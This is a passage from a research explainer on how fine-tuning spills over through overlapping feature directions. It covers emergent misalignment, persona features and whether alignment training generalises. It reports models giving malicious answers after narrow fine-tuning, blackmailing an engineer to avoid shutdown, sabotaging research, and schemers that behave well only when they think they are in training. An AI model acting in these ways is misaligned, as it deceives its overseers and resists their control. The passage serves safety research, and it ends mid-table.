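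To test isolation, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved a problem. Over 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. Mathematical accuracy was similar. Other measures improved much less. The share of the original wording that survived rose from 0.763 to 0.773, and a measure of change in the active features fell from 0.222 to 0.214. The two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both of these measures.

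This is promising but limited evidence that lower overlap makes interventions cleaner. Changing a name should not affect the arithmetic in any case, and the experiment exchanged activations instead of taking gradient steps. Most of the overlap also cannot be removed. The autoencoder's 65,536 directions share 2,304 dimensions, so if they have length one, the average total squared shift per unit gained cannot fall below 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27. The autoencoder keeps only the 20 most active features on each token, which probably hides much of this shift.

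### Confining the update to chosen weights

Restricting which weights can move mainly changes where the spillover appears, as the earlier table of weight types showed. But confinement can remove the spillover if the chosen weights serve no other feature. Suppose we add a third dimension to the pentagon's hidden layer and let training change only the weights for that dimension. Feature 1's direction becomes (1, 0, a), and its own response rises to 1 + a². With a = 0.5 this is 1.25, and no overlap has changed because the other arrows have a zero in the new dimension. The price is an extra dimension. (The value of a also has to start slightly above zero, because otherwise its gradient is zero.)

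*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method that lets the developer choose which part of the network each piece of training data may change. During the backward pass, the method multiplies the gradients by a mask, usually 1 where learning may happen and 0 elsewhere. It works with any gradient-based optimiser.

However, the mask depends on the data, so it cannot separate features that always occur together, like the dogs and leads in the earlier example. Training can write both into the reserved part of the network.

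Freezing the weights that seem to matter most for a protected behaviour is less reliable. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites earlier work in which freezing safety-critical neurons did not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks. This makes sense because the unfrozen weights also affect the same outputs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts an update to a few independent directions in each weight matrix, but it doesn't keep those directions from overlapping with other features. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. In Sun and colleagues' two-stage safety training of Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction-following score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training and to 29.4 with LoRA.

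### Checking a claim that only one feature changed

These questions help to judge a claim that training changed one feature alone.

1. Which responses did the researchers measure? In a toy model, they should check all three kinds of spillover (in other outputs, in the trained output and in other features' own responses), preferably before any ReLU. In a language model, they should include behaviours that the method did not try to protect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found similar task scores for all their methods, even though refusals of harmless requests by Mistral ranged from 4% to 66%. An unchanged internal direction is not enough either. Logit matching kept Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged (a cosine of 0.976 with the original), but the model still answered 46.7% of harmful requests.
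2. On which inputs? The test needs inputs with the trained feature alone, other features alone, and combinations that are likely in use, with the features at full strength. Inputs that resemble the training set can miss false responses elsewhere, and so can inputs that resemble only the replayed data.
3. After how many steps, and for how much gain? A test after one step can miss a shift that a bias still hides or that grows with the square of the training time. When comparing two methods, the researchers should train both until the chosen feature has gained the same amount, and then test again after any further fine-tuning.

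## Testing the prediction on fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When GPT-4o was trained on wrong car advice, its ideas for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

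The toy model suggests that if the feature direction for insecure code overlaps with the directions of harmful features, strengthening the insecure-code feature should also strengthen the harmful ones. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* and tested it on five open models.

### From sparse autoencoders to a prediction

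Minegishi and colleagues estimated the feature directions with sparse autoencoders, which turn an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

rebuilt h = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero, and column j of W_dec is the estimated direction d_j of feature j. Minegishi and colleagues used published autoencoders with about 16,000 to 46,000 features, generally the narrowest available.

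Their derivation takes two lines. Fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation along the insecure-code direction, by some amount α, and the strength of every other feature then changes by its dot product with that push:

change in h ≈ α d_insecure

change in f_j ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure)

Given the toy model's result for a push on the hidden layer with the readouts fixed, harmful features should rise in proportion to their cosine similarity with the features that the training data strengthen.

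Minegishi and colleagues identified features for insecure code by showing the model examples of secure and insecure code, each followed by a request to classify it. They kept the 100 features whose strength at the last token correlated most with the insecure label. They also selected 100 features for secure code, and 100 toxic features using texts with very high or very low toxicity scores. For each group of code features, they report the average of the highest cosine similarities with the toxic features.

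Minegishi and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on secure or insecure code and asked it eight questions, such as "What is your wish?". GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Before fine-tuning, no model gave any misaligned answers.

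The values in the table's second column, calculated for comparison, are about 2.5 times the typical random overlap of 1/√m, because each similarity is the highest of 100 cosines.

| Model | Similarity expected for random directions | Secure code: similarity to toxic | Secure code: misaligned answers | Insecure code: similarity to toxic | Insecure code: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
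| Gemma-2 2B | 0.052 | 0.047 | 56 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.042 | 0.044 | 16 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.045 | 11 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.047 | 0.076 | 11 | 0.168 | 81 |

### Does similarity predict misalignment?

Part of the prediction holds in all five models. Insecure-code features are between 3.6 and 7.8 times as close to toxic features as random directions would be, while secure-code features are mostly near the random level. Fine-tuning on insecure code also produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on secure code in each model.

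However, the size of the similarity does not predict the number of misaligned answers across model families. The correlation between the two across the five models is 0.03. Llama has the highest similarity but produced only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss produced 81 with a lower similarity than Gemma-2 2B or 9B.

Minegishi and colleagues emphasise the three Gemma models, where the counts fall with similarity. But three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and this is also their order of size. Subtracting the counts for secure code leaves 41, 47 and 6, which weakens the pattern further. After fine-tuning on wrong health, career or legal advice, the 9B model gave the most misaligned answers each time, with counts of 503 to 546, compared with 297 to 419 for the 2B model.

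Comparing different training sets in a single model gives the prediction more support. In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity was 0.209 for insecure code, 0.254 for wrong health advice, 0.270 for career advice and 0.280 for legal advice. The corresponding counts were 97, 297, 419 and 347, and their correlation with similarity was 0.94. However, that correlation is based on only four points, and code differs from advice in another relevant way. Wang and colleagues point out that models trained on insecure code tend to answer with code, which does not count as misaligned.

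The results for secure code are harder for the theory to explain. Training on secure code led Gemma-2 2B to give 56 misaligned answers, although the code's features were no closer to toxic features than random directions are. Insecure code led to only 6 misaligned answers in Gemma-2 27B, where the similarity to toxic features was three times higher. Something other than overlap with toxic features must account for many of the 2B model's answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) similarly found that training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

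General damage to the model could be part of the reason. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and that it changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts also substantially changed the misalignment measured in Qwen models. Minegishi and colleagues report counts without the number of answers sampled, so the comparison between models is weak evidence in either direction. Comparisons within one model, with a matched harmless training set, are more reliable.

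### Doubts about the measured overlap

Minegishi and colleagues' feature selection could have raised the similarity. They recorded features after asking the model to classify the content, so some of the selected features may represent the classification the model is about to give, such as "this is the bad kind", rather than anything specific to insecure code. Automated descriptions of the insecure-code features are some evidence against this, since they mostly mention ordinary programming matters such as file handling and user permissions.

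A feature that appeared in both the insecure-code and toxic lists would have a similarity of 1 with itself. In Gemma-2 2B, 17 such features of the 100 would raise the average from the random level to 0.209, even if the other 83 had no special relation to toxicity. Minegishi and colleagues do not mention checking for duplicates. Using the highest cosine also leaves out each feature's overlaps with the other 99 toxic features, and a push could lower some of those features.

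The autoencoders themselves may create overlap. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few directions can blend correlated features, so that the direction it learns for one contains part of the other. In its toy example, the blending disappeared when the autoencoder was wide enough for every feature, or when training strongly penalised active features. If insecure code and hostile language often occur together in the training text, a narrow autoencoder could make their directions look closer than they are in the model. Repeating the measurement with wider autoencoders, which already exist for the Gemma and Llama models, would help test this.

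### Filtering the training data by similarity

Minegishi and colleagues also used the similarity to choose training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half whose activations were closest to toxic feature directions, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The table compares this with other ways of removing data. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts insecure code, so lower is better.

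| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language model as judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Filtering by geometry reduced misaligned answers by 34.5% in the 2B model. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced them from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53. If the answers are independent, the gap between geometric and random filtering is a little over twice its standard error in the 2B model and almost three times in the 9B model. The difference between 57 misaligned answers with geometric filtering and 59 with a judge is far too small to show that geometry works better. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because it was instructed to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely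 buggy or poorly written.

The filter probably kept much of the insecure code and removed the examples that contributed most to the misaligned answers. After training on the filtered data, the model gave 57 misaligned answers, close to the 56 it gave after training on secure code alone, which could mean that the filter removed nearly all the insecure code. But in that case the model should have predicted insecure code less well than it did after random removal, and its perplexity on that code was slightly lower.

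This makes the filter useful, but it doesn't show that superposition caused the damage. The filter compared each example's whole activation with toxic feature directions. An example could score highly because a toxic feature is active in it, or because other active features overlap with that feature. In the first case, training could strengthen the toxic feature even if all feature directions were perpendicular. To isolate the effect of overlap, one could filter only by the part of the score that comes from interference and keep examples in which the toxic features are active.

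### Moving an activation and moving the weights

The derivation moves an activation directly, whereas fine-tuning changes weights. For a matrix between two layers, the earlier calculation gave a product of two overlaps. If one step trains on a prompt with activation h_train, the change in a toxic readout on a different prompt is

ηe (d_toxic · d_insecure)(h_train · h_test)

Minegishi and colleagues' formula contains only the first overlap. Suppose that overlap is 0.209, all vectors have length one, and the two prompts' activations have a cosine of 0.3. Each one-unit increase in the insecure-code readout on the training prompt then raises the toxic readout on the test prompt by 0.063 instead of 0.209. If the prompts' activations were perpendicular, the toxic readout would not rise.

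Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this missing factor. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and compared activations at each prompt's last token before and after. If a test prompt's activations already lay mostly in the directions used by the training prompts, they tended to shift in the same way as the training prompts' activations. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. It explained only 26% in the last layer, and averaging over all the prompt's tokens also gave much weaker results. Overlap between prompts therefore seems to matter as well as overlap between features, although the experiment did not change either directly.

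If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, it would act like a hidden bias in the toy model, shifting overlapping readouts on every input, and the derivation would need no second factor. Two studies found that narrow fine-tuning often comes close to this.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adapters on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They measured what an adapter in one layer added to the activations on training examples and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors almost always lay along nearly the same line. Training a single fixed vector instead of an adapter produced the same broad generalisation about as well or better on every task except one with a hidden trigger. For the risk task, they added the vector at the last token of every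 prompt, regardless of topic.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how activations changed in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. For each model, they averaged the change over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. The average change reflected the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on risky financial advice, for example, it pointed towards words such as "stocks" and "investments". A language model that could see these changes identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for one that could only question the models.

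In three models trained on documents containing false facts, Minder and colleagues tested whether the offset helped the models fit their training data. They replaced the activation's component along the offset with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two. The offset thus seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time.

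A constant offset raises the loss on unrelated text, and mixing such text into the fine-tuning data reduced the offset substantially, even at one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples. In some models, this also weakened learning of the false facts that the training was meant to teach. Broad training on conversations left little or no visible offset, so the simple derivation probably describes narrow fine-tuning much better than it describes the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

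### How fine-tuning changes existing features

The prediction also assumes that feature directions measured before fine-tuning remain meaningful afterwards. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) tested this by applying sparse autoencoders trained on six base models to the chat versions of those models. The autoencoders rebuilt the chat models' activations only about 7–9% less accurately. They worked reasonably well even on tokens where the two models' activations differed considerably, although different features were active there. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones, which they call feature drift.

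They also tested the effect on behaviour by measuring how often Gemma-2 2B refused harmful requests. They selected the 64 base-model features that, in the chat model, were most strongly activated by harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Removing a combination of these features lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A combination chosen from activity in the base model shared only five of the 64 features and had much weaker effects. The directions existed before chat training, but many did not yet respond to harmful requests.

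These findings fit the toy calculations with fixed readouts better than those with tied weights, where the feature vectors also change. The match is approximate, since the 64 features reproduced the model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use, and measured how much its features changed. The cosine between activations before and after training was at least 0.96 in every layer tested, but the cosine between the lists of feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. These figures are compatible because a cosine of 0.96 still allows a perpendicular change of about 29% of the original activation's length, which can switch many weak features on or off.

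Chopra then pushed the original activations along the main directions of change to see which features switched on or off. Some had no obvious connection to the task. After training on logical inference, for example, four of the ten most affected features in a late layer concerned code. This resembles spillover, but each percentage in the study is based on only 10 to 50 features, and features labelled as incidental may still be useful to the task. In the late layer, the share labelled as incidental mostly fell in wider autoencoders, from 42.5% to 12% for tool use, so part of the effect may come from autoencoders that mix several features. Chopra also subtracted the average change before the analysis, which removes any constant offset.

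### Shared space, shared meaning or an easier solution

If insecure-code and toxic features overlap, there are two possible reasons. The model may have packed unrelated features into the same space, or it may have placed these features close together because they are related. Minegishi and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that people discuss insecure code in informal forums where hostile language is common, and that training places features side by side when they occur together. The toy model can do the same when space is short. Minegishi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which related features formed clusters.

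Wang and colleagues give a different account based on personas. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Adopting such a character makes wrong answers more likely, so fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the character, including the rest of its behaviour. On this account, the harmful feature rises because it reduces the training loss. In the toy model's terms, it is one of the features being trained, so its rise is not spillover.

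They tested this with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o. They compared feature strengths before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment. The one with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

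These interventions show that the feature controls behaviour, but not why training strengthened it, since both explanations predict the same result. Other findings favour the persona account more clearly:

- Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Accidental overlap gives no reason for features to match the style of the training data in this way.
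- Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, and some models mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

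Wang and colleagues also found that models without safety training became misaligned, so forgetting that training cannot be the whole explanation. The directions of the ten persona features were far from identical but significantly closer to one another than random directions are, so strengthening one feature could also strengthen the others.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer another explanation, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. A model reaches a generally misaligned solution much more easily, by measures of efficiency and stability, than one in which it misbehaves only in the training domain. The toy model shows a small version of this, since a push had to be longer to leave an overlapping readout unchanged. Overlap could therefore be one reason a general solution is easier, whether the features are related in meaning or only overlap in direction.

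Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, looking for one that gave better broad alignment at the same or a lower training loss. None gave much improvement, and the largest was about 4 points out of 100 when measured on 200 or more test questions. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but the schedules may all have led to the same region of weights, and no run penalised changes outside the training domain.

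### Experiments that could tell them apart

Four experiments could help to distinguish accidental overlap from a shared meaning or persona.

| Experiment | If accidental overlap is the cause | If a shared meaning or persona is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train the original model again from new random weights | Different unrelated features overlap with insecure code, and the side effects change | Much the same features rise again |
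| Compare toxic features with unrelated features that have the same cosine with the training direction | Both groups rise equally | Toxic features rise more |
| Remove the toxic component after fine-tuning and measure the loss on the narrow training data | The loss barely changes or falls | The loss rises |
| Reduce the overlap, then fine-tune again | Misalignment falls | Misalignment largely remains if the persona still helps to fit the data |

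Retraining from new random weights would be the most direct test of whether an overlap is accidental or reflects shared meaning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) trained separate encoders to store the same features and found that their overlap matrices differed, so accidental overlaps should change from model to model. Minegishi and colleagues found excess similarity between insecure-code and toxic features in all five of their models, which suggests shared meaning, unless the similarity comes from how they chose the features.

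Repeating only the fine-tuning would be less informative, because every run starts with the same feature directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model it examined, a result that either explanation could produce. Repeated fine-tuning can still show whether side effects depend on the particular solution. In one of Wang, Engels and colleagues' tasks, new random seeds produced fixed vectors with low similarity to one another. Such vectors should have different accidental side effects, so harmful behaviour that appeared with all of them would need another explanation.

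Comparing unrelated features with the same cosine similarity would take the least compute of any test, since it needs only activations from before and after fine-tuning. Minegishi and colleagues tracked how strongly the activations of Gemma-2 2B pointed along insecure-code, secure-code and toxic features during training. The insecure-code and toxic measurements rose together as misaligned answers became more common. To show that cosine similarity itself drives the rise, a test would also have to include features unrelated to harm, and measure them before the autoencoder's threshold is applied so that small shifts remain visible.

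Minder and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the loss test and found that removing the offset made the models worse on their own training data. However, those models had learned false facts, and the offset represented the training subject rather than a toxic persona. Nobody appears to have reduced the overlap and then repeated the fine-tuning. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational and leave this kind of intervention to future work.

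Any of these tests would also need controls for the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code could reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues found that such rapid reversals largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They also found that sudden changes in the adapter weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

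## Applying the result to a model's dispositions

In emergent misalignment, narrow training strengthens dispositions that nobody meant to train. Developers usually want to strengthen one disposition, such as honesty, without also strengthening a rival, such as a drive to behave well only to pass training. The toy calculations apply here only as far as dispositions resemble toy features. A disposition would need a direction that stays much the same across prompts and through training, and its readout would have to cause behaviour rather than merely correlate with it. To predict the effect on rivals, we would also need to know which of them are active on the training inputs.

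### Finding a direction for a trait

Researchers usually find a trait's direction by subtracting averages. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) used texts labelled as high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In each layer, they averaged the model's activations at the last token separately for the high and low texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the trait's direction, often called a persona vector. Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which strengthens or weakens the trait without changing any weights.

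The subtraction picks up anything that differs between the two sets of texts, including length or tone, so the result may not capture the trait alone. Bhandari and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. The evidence for stability through training looks better. Galichin and colleagues found that the main effect of chat training is to change when existing features are active, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites several similar results.

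Evidence that these readouts drive behaviour is mixed. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to fit trait directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions predicted the trait scores of fictional characters and separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of a trait, but other context in the prompt could easily override the effect of steering with them. A training step that raises such a readout might therefore change the measurement more than the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is more encouraging about dispositions, since it found that steering worked much better for traits such as neuroticism and sycophancy than for imitating public figures, which also requires facts about the person.

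### How much does steering one trait move another?

Researchers disagree about the angles between trait directions. The regression directions in Llama were approximately orthogonal, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study that found that the Big Five directions are dependent on one another.

In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. Carelessness rose by only 0.18 points for each point of nervousness, which supports the paper's conclusion that steering remains highly targeted. However, carelessness rose to 6.5 times its original score, close to the 7.4 times for nervousness, and this matters if even a low level of the unintended trait is harmful. It is unclear from these scores whether the directions overlap or nervous writing simply looks careless.

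If traits overlap because of their meaning, the side effects should follow a pattern. Human personality traits tend to form two clusters, one of conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and one of extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering moved the intended trait most but also shifted the others. In 46% of cases, all four correlations measured for a pair of traits had the signs that the two clusters predict. This result is hard to interpret because the rate expected by chance would be 6% if the four signs were independent, but 50% if they always agreed with one another.

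These experiments changed activations, not weights. Bhandari and colleagues cite one result closer to training, in which researchers merged models that had each learned a different trait. Control over the traits fell when all five models were merged, apparently because the weight changes interfered with each other.

### A disposition as a bundle of features

Honesty probably consists of several features, which might include noticing that a statement is false, admitting uncertainty and correcting a user's mistake. We can treat a disposition as a set of features and its direction as the sum of the features' directions, scaled to length one.

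Suppose honesty and a rival each consist of 30 features with directions of length one. The directions within each bundle, a_1 to a_30 and b_1 to b_30, are perpendicular to one another, and every a_i overlaps with every b_j by either 0.01 or −0.01. The sum of 30 perpendicular unit arrows has length √30, so the cosine between the two bundles is

(1/30) × Σ_i Σ_j (a_i · b_j)

The double sum has 900 terms. If every overlap is 0.01, the sum is 9 and the cosine is 0.3. If the overlaps have the same size but random signs, most of the terms cancel, leaving a typical sum of 0.01 × √900 = 0.3, positive or negative, and a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude.

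Bundling therefore makes systematic overlap 30 times as large and leaves accidental overlap unchanged. Even if only 55% of the overlaps are positive and 45% are negative, the cosine is about 0.03, three times the typical random value.

The same difference appears in individual features when a push raises each honesty feature by one unit. With matching signs, every rival feature rises by 0.3. With random signs, a typical rival feature moves by 0.055, and about as many fall as rise.

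A systematic overlap of 0.01 would be hard to see in any single pair, because unrelated directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. Averaged over 900 pairs, however, the accidental overlaps shrink to about 0.0005, and a shared 0.01 would be obvious. Comparing whole bundles would therefore detect an overlap spread thinly over many pairs, but the highest cosine for each group of features, which Minegishi and colleagues recorded, would largely miss it.

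The calculation assumes that the features within each bundle are perpendicular. If they overlap by 0.05, the bundle's vector is longer and the cosine falls from 0.3 to 0.12, but the contrast with random signs remains.

Accidental overlap may also be less common than the toy model suggests. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks mostly do not use superposition. In Cammarata's audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. An audit of neurons cannot rule out overlap between directions that each involve many neurons. But if Cammarata is right, most spillover between dispositions would come from features that are related in meaning.

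### Negative overlap

If all 900 overlaps were −0.01, the cosine would be −0.3, and a push that strengthened honesty would weaken the rival. There is some reason to expect this for opposites such as honesty and deceit, because they rarely occur in the same statement and the toy model tends to give such features opposing directions.

A developer could not rely on it, though. Overlap is symmetric, so later training that strengthened the rival would weaken honesty. The result also depends on which weights move. Suppose the bundles have a cosine of −0.3 in two successive layers and training changes the matrix between them. When honesty is active, the rival's readout falls by 0.3 for each unit that honesty gains. When only the rival is active, its readout instead rises by (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09. A test on honest answers would therefore show the rival weakening, even though it now responds more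 strongly to its own inputs.

### Rivals that produce the same behaviour

Unlike deceit, a drive to pass training produces the same good behaviour as honesty on training inputs. The main risk therefore comes from the drive and honesty being active together, as with the dogs and leads in an earlier section, and this risk would remain even if their directions were exactly perpendicular.

A small model shows what training does. Let a_H be how active honesty is and c_H how strongly it leads to good behaviour, and define a_P and c_P in the same way for the drive to pass training:

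good behaviour = a_H c_H + a_P c_P

The target is 1, and training can change all four numbers. A gradient step adds ηe c_H to a_H and ηe a_H to c_H, and it updates the drive's two numbers in the same way. If a and c start equal for each disposition, the step multiplies all four numbers by 1 + ηe.

Suppose honesty initially contributes 0.4 to good behaviour and the drive contributes 0.1. By the time training reaches its target, both contributions have doubled, to 0.8 and 0.2, so their ratio is still four to one. In real use, where the model no longer expects its behaviour to affect training, the drive contributes nothing and good behaviour drops from 1.0 to 0.8.

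Training inputs on which the drive is inactive would change this. If they make up half of the data, honesty has to reach 1 by itself on those inputs, and the two contributions together overshoot the target on the other half. With small steps, the drive's contribution first rises to about 0.13 and then shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because the error that causes the decline shrinks too. The contribution takes about ten times as long to fall to half its peak as honesty takes to reach 0.85.

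Such inputs are hard to supply, because by definition this drive is active whenever the model treats an input as training. Only inputs that the model mistakes for real use would separate the two. Another way to test for the drive is to offer a high reward for bad behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls this an "honest test" and points out that a model that seeks reward will take the offer. A model that seeks to keep its influence after training may refuse it to avoid detection, and would then look the same as an honest one.

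### When alignment training spreads

Alignment training gives more direct evidence about whether dispositions spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on agentic misalignment, in which some models took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its misalignment over three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

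| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

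In the last dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the inputs resemble the tests much less. Training on this dataset still matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, although under the toy model's formula for a matrix between layers, less similar inputs should produce less transfer.

The answers seem to explain much of the difference. The second and third rows use the same kind of dilemma and the same choice of action, but the answers in the third row give ethical reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misalignment rose from about 1% to 19%. An answer that gives reasons may strengthen a bundle of many honesty-related features at once, while one that only avoids the bad action may strengthen few. This is only one possible reading,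 because Kutasov and colleagues did not measure features.

The effects of training on documents also generalized. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written about the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of document training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

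### When it stays narrow

The same research found that training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered misalignment on those tests but not in separate automated audits. This pattern could result from a disposition tied to one kind of situation, or from a drive to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. Training on the advice dataset gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit, which is better evidence of a broad change.

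Even after the broader training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of what training strengthened may therefore be tied to a named character and be less active when the model writes as someone else.

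Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about this kind of training in general. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this view, as it reports several datasets that failed to generalise and a few that did.

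OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a clearer conflict. Midtraining trains a model on additional documents between general pretraining and fine-tuning. Documents about misaligned AIs made OpenAI's model less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned AIs and documents about misaligned AIs gave similar results. OpenAI describes these as early negative results. Its documents and model differed from Anthropic's, and either difference could explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's model but tended not to in OpenAI's.

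Earlier training can also determine how the effects of later training spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. The toy model has the same property because the spillover from a gradient step depends on the current weights as well as the training example.

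### Are dispositions separable?

Some researchers treat dispositions as units that training can select among. The behavioral selection model describes an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions and may operate only in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose actions earn reward. Three kinds of motivation can then do equally well in training:

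- fitness-seekers, which aim at reward or at something closely tied to being selected
- schemers, which want influence after training for some further purpose
- kludges, which combine several narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward

In the argument for separability, motivations are a way to predict what an AI does, and the network need not contain a mechanism for each one. The patterns of behaviour only have to be able to gain influence at different rates, which they could do even if their directions overlap.

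Marks and colleagues argue for a more entangled picture, called the persona selection model. Like Wang and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment, it starts from the characters that a model learns during pretraining. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training makes the Assistant more like that character, including in traits that the example did not show. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might, although nothing in the training rewarded that answer.

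The two pictures lead to different expectations for a training run:

| Training run | If training selects separable patterns | If traits come together in characters |
|---|---|---|
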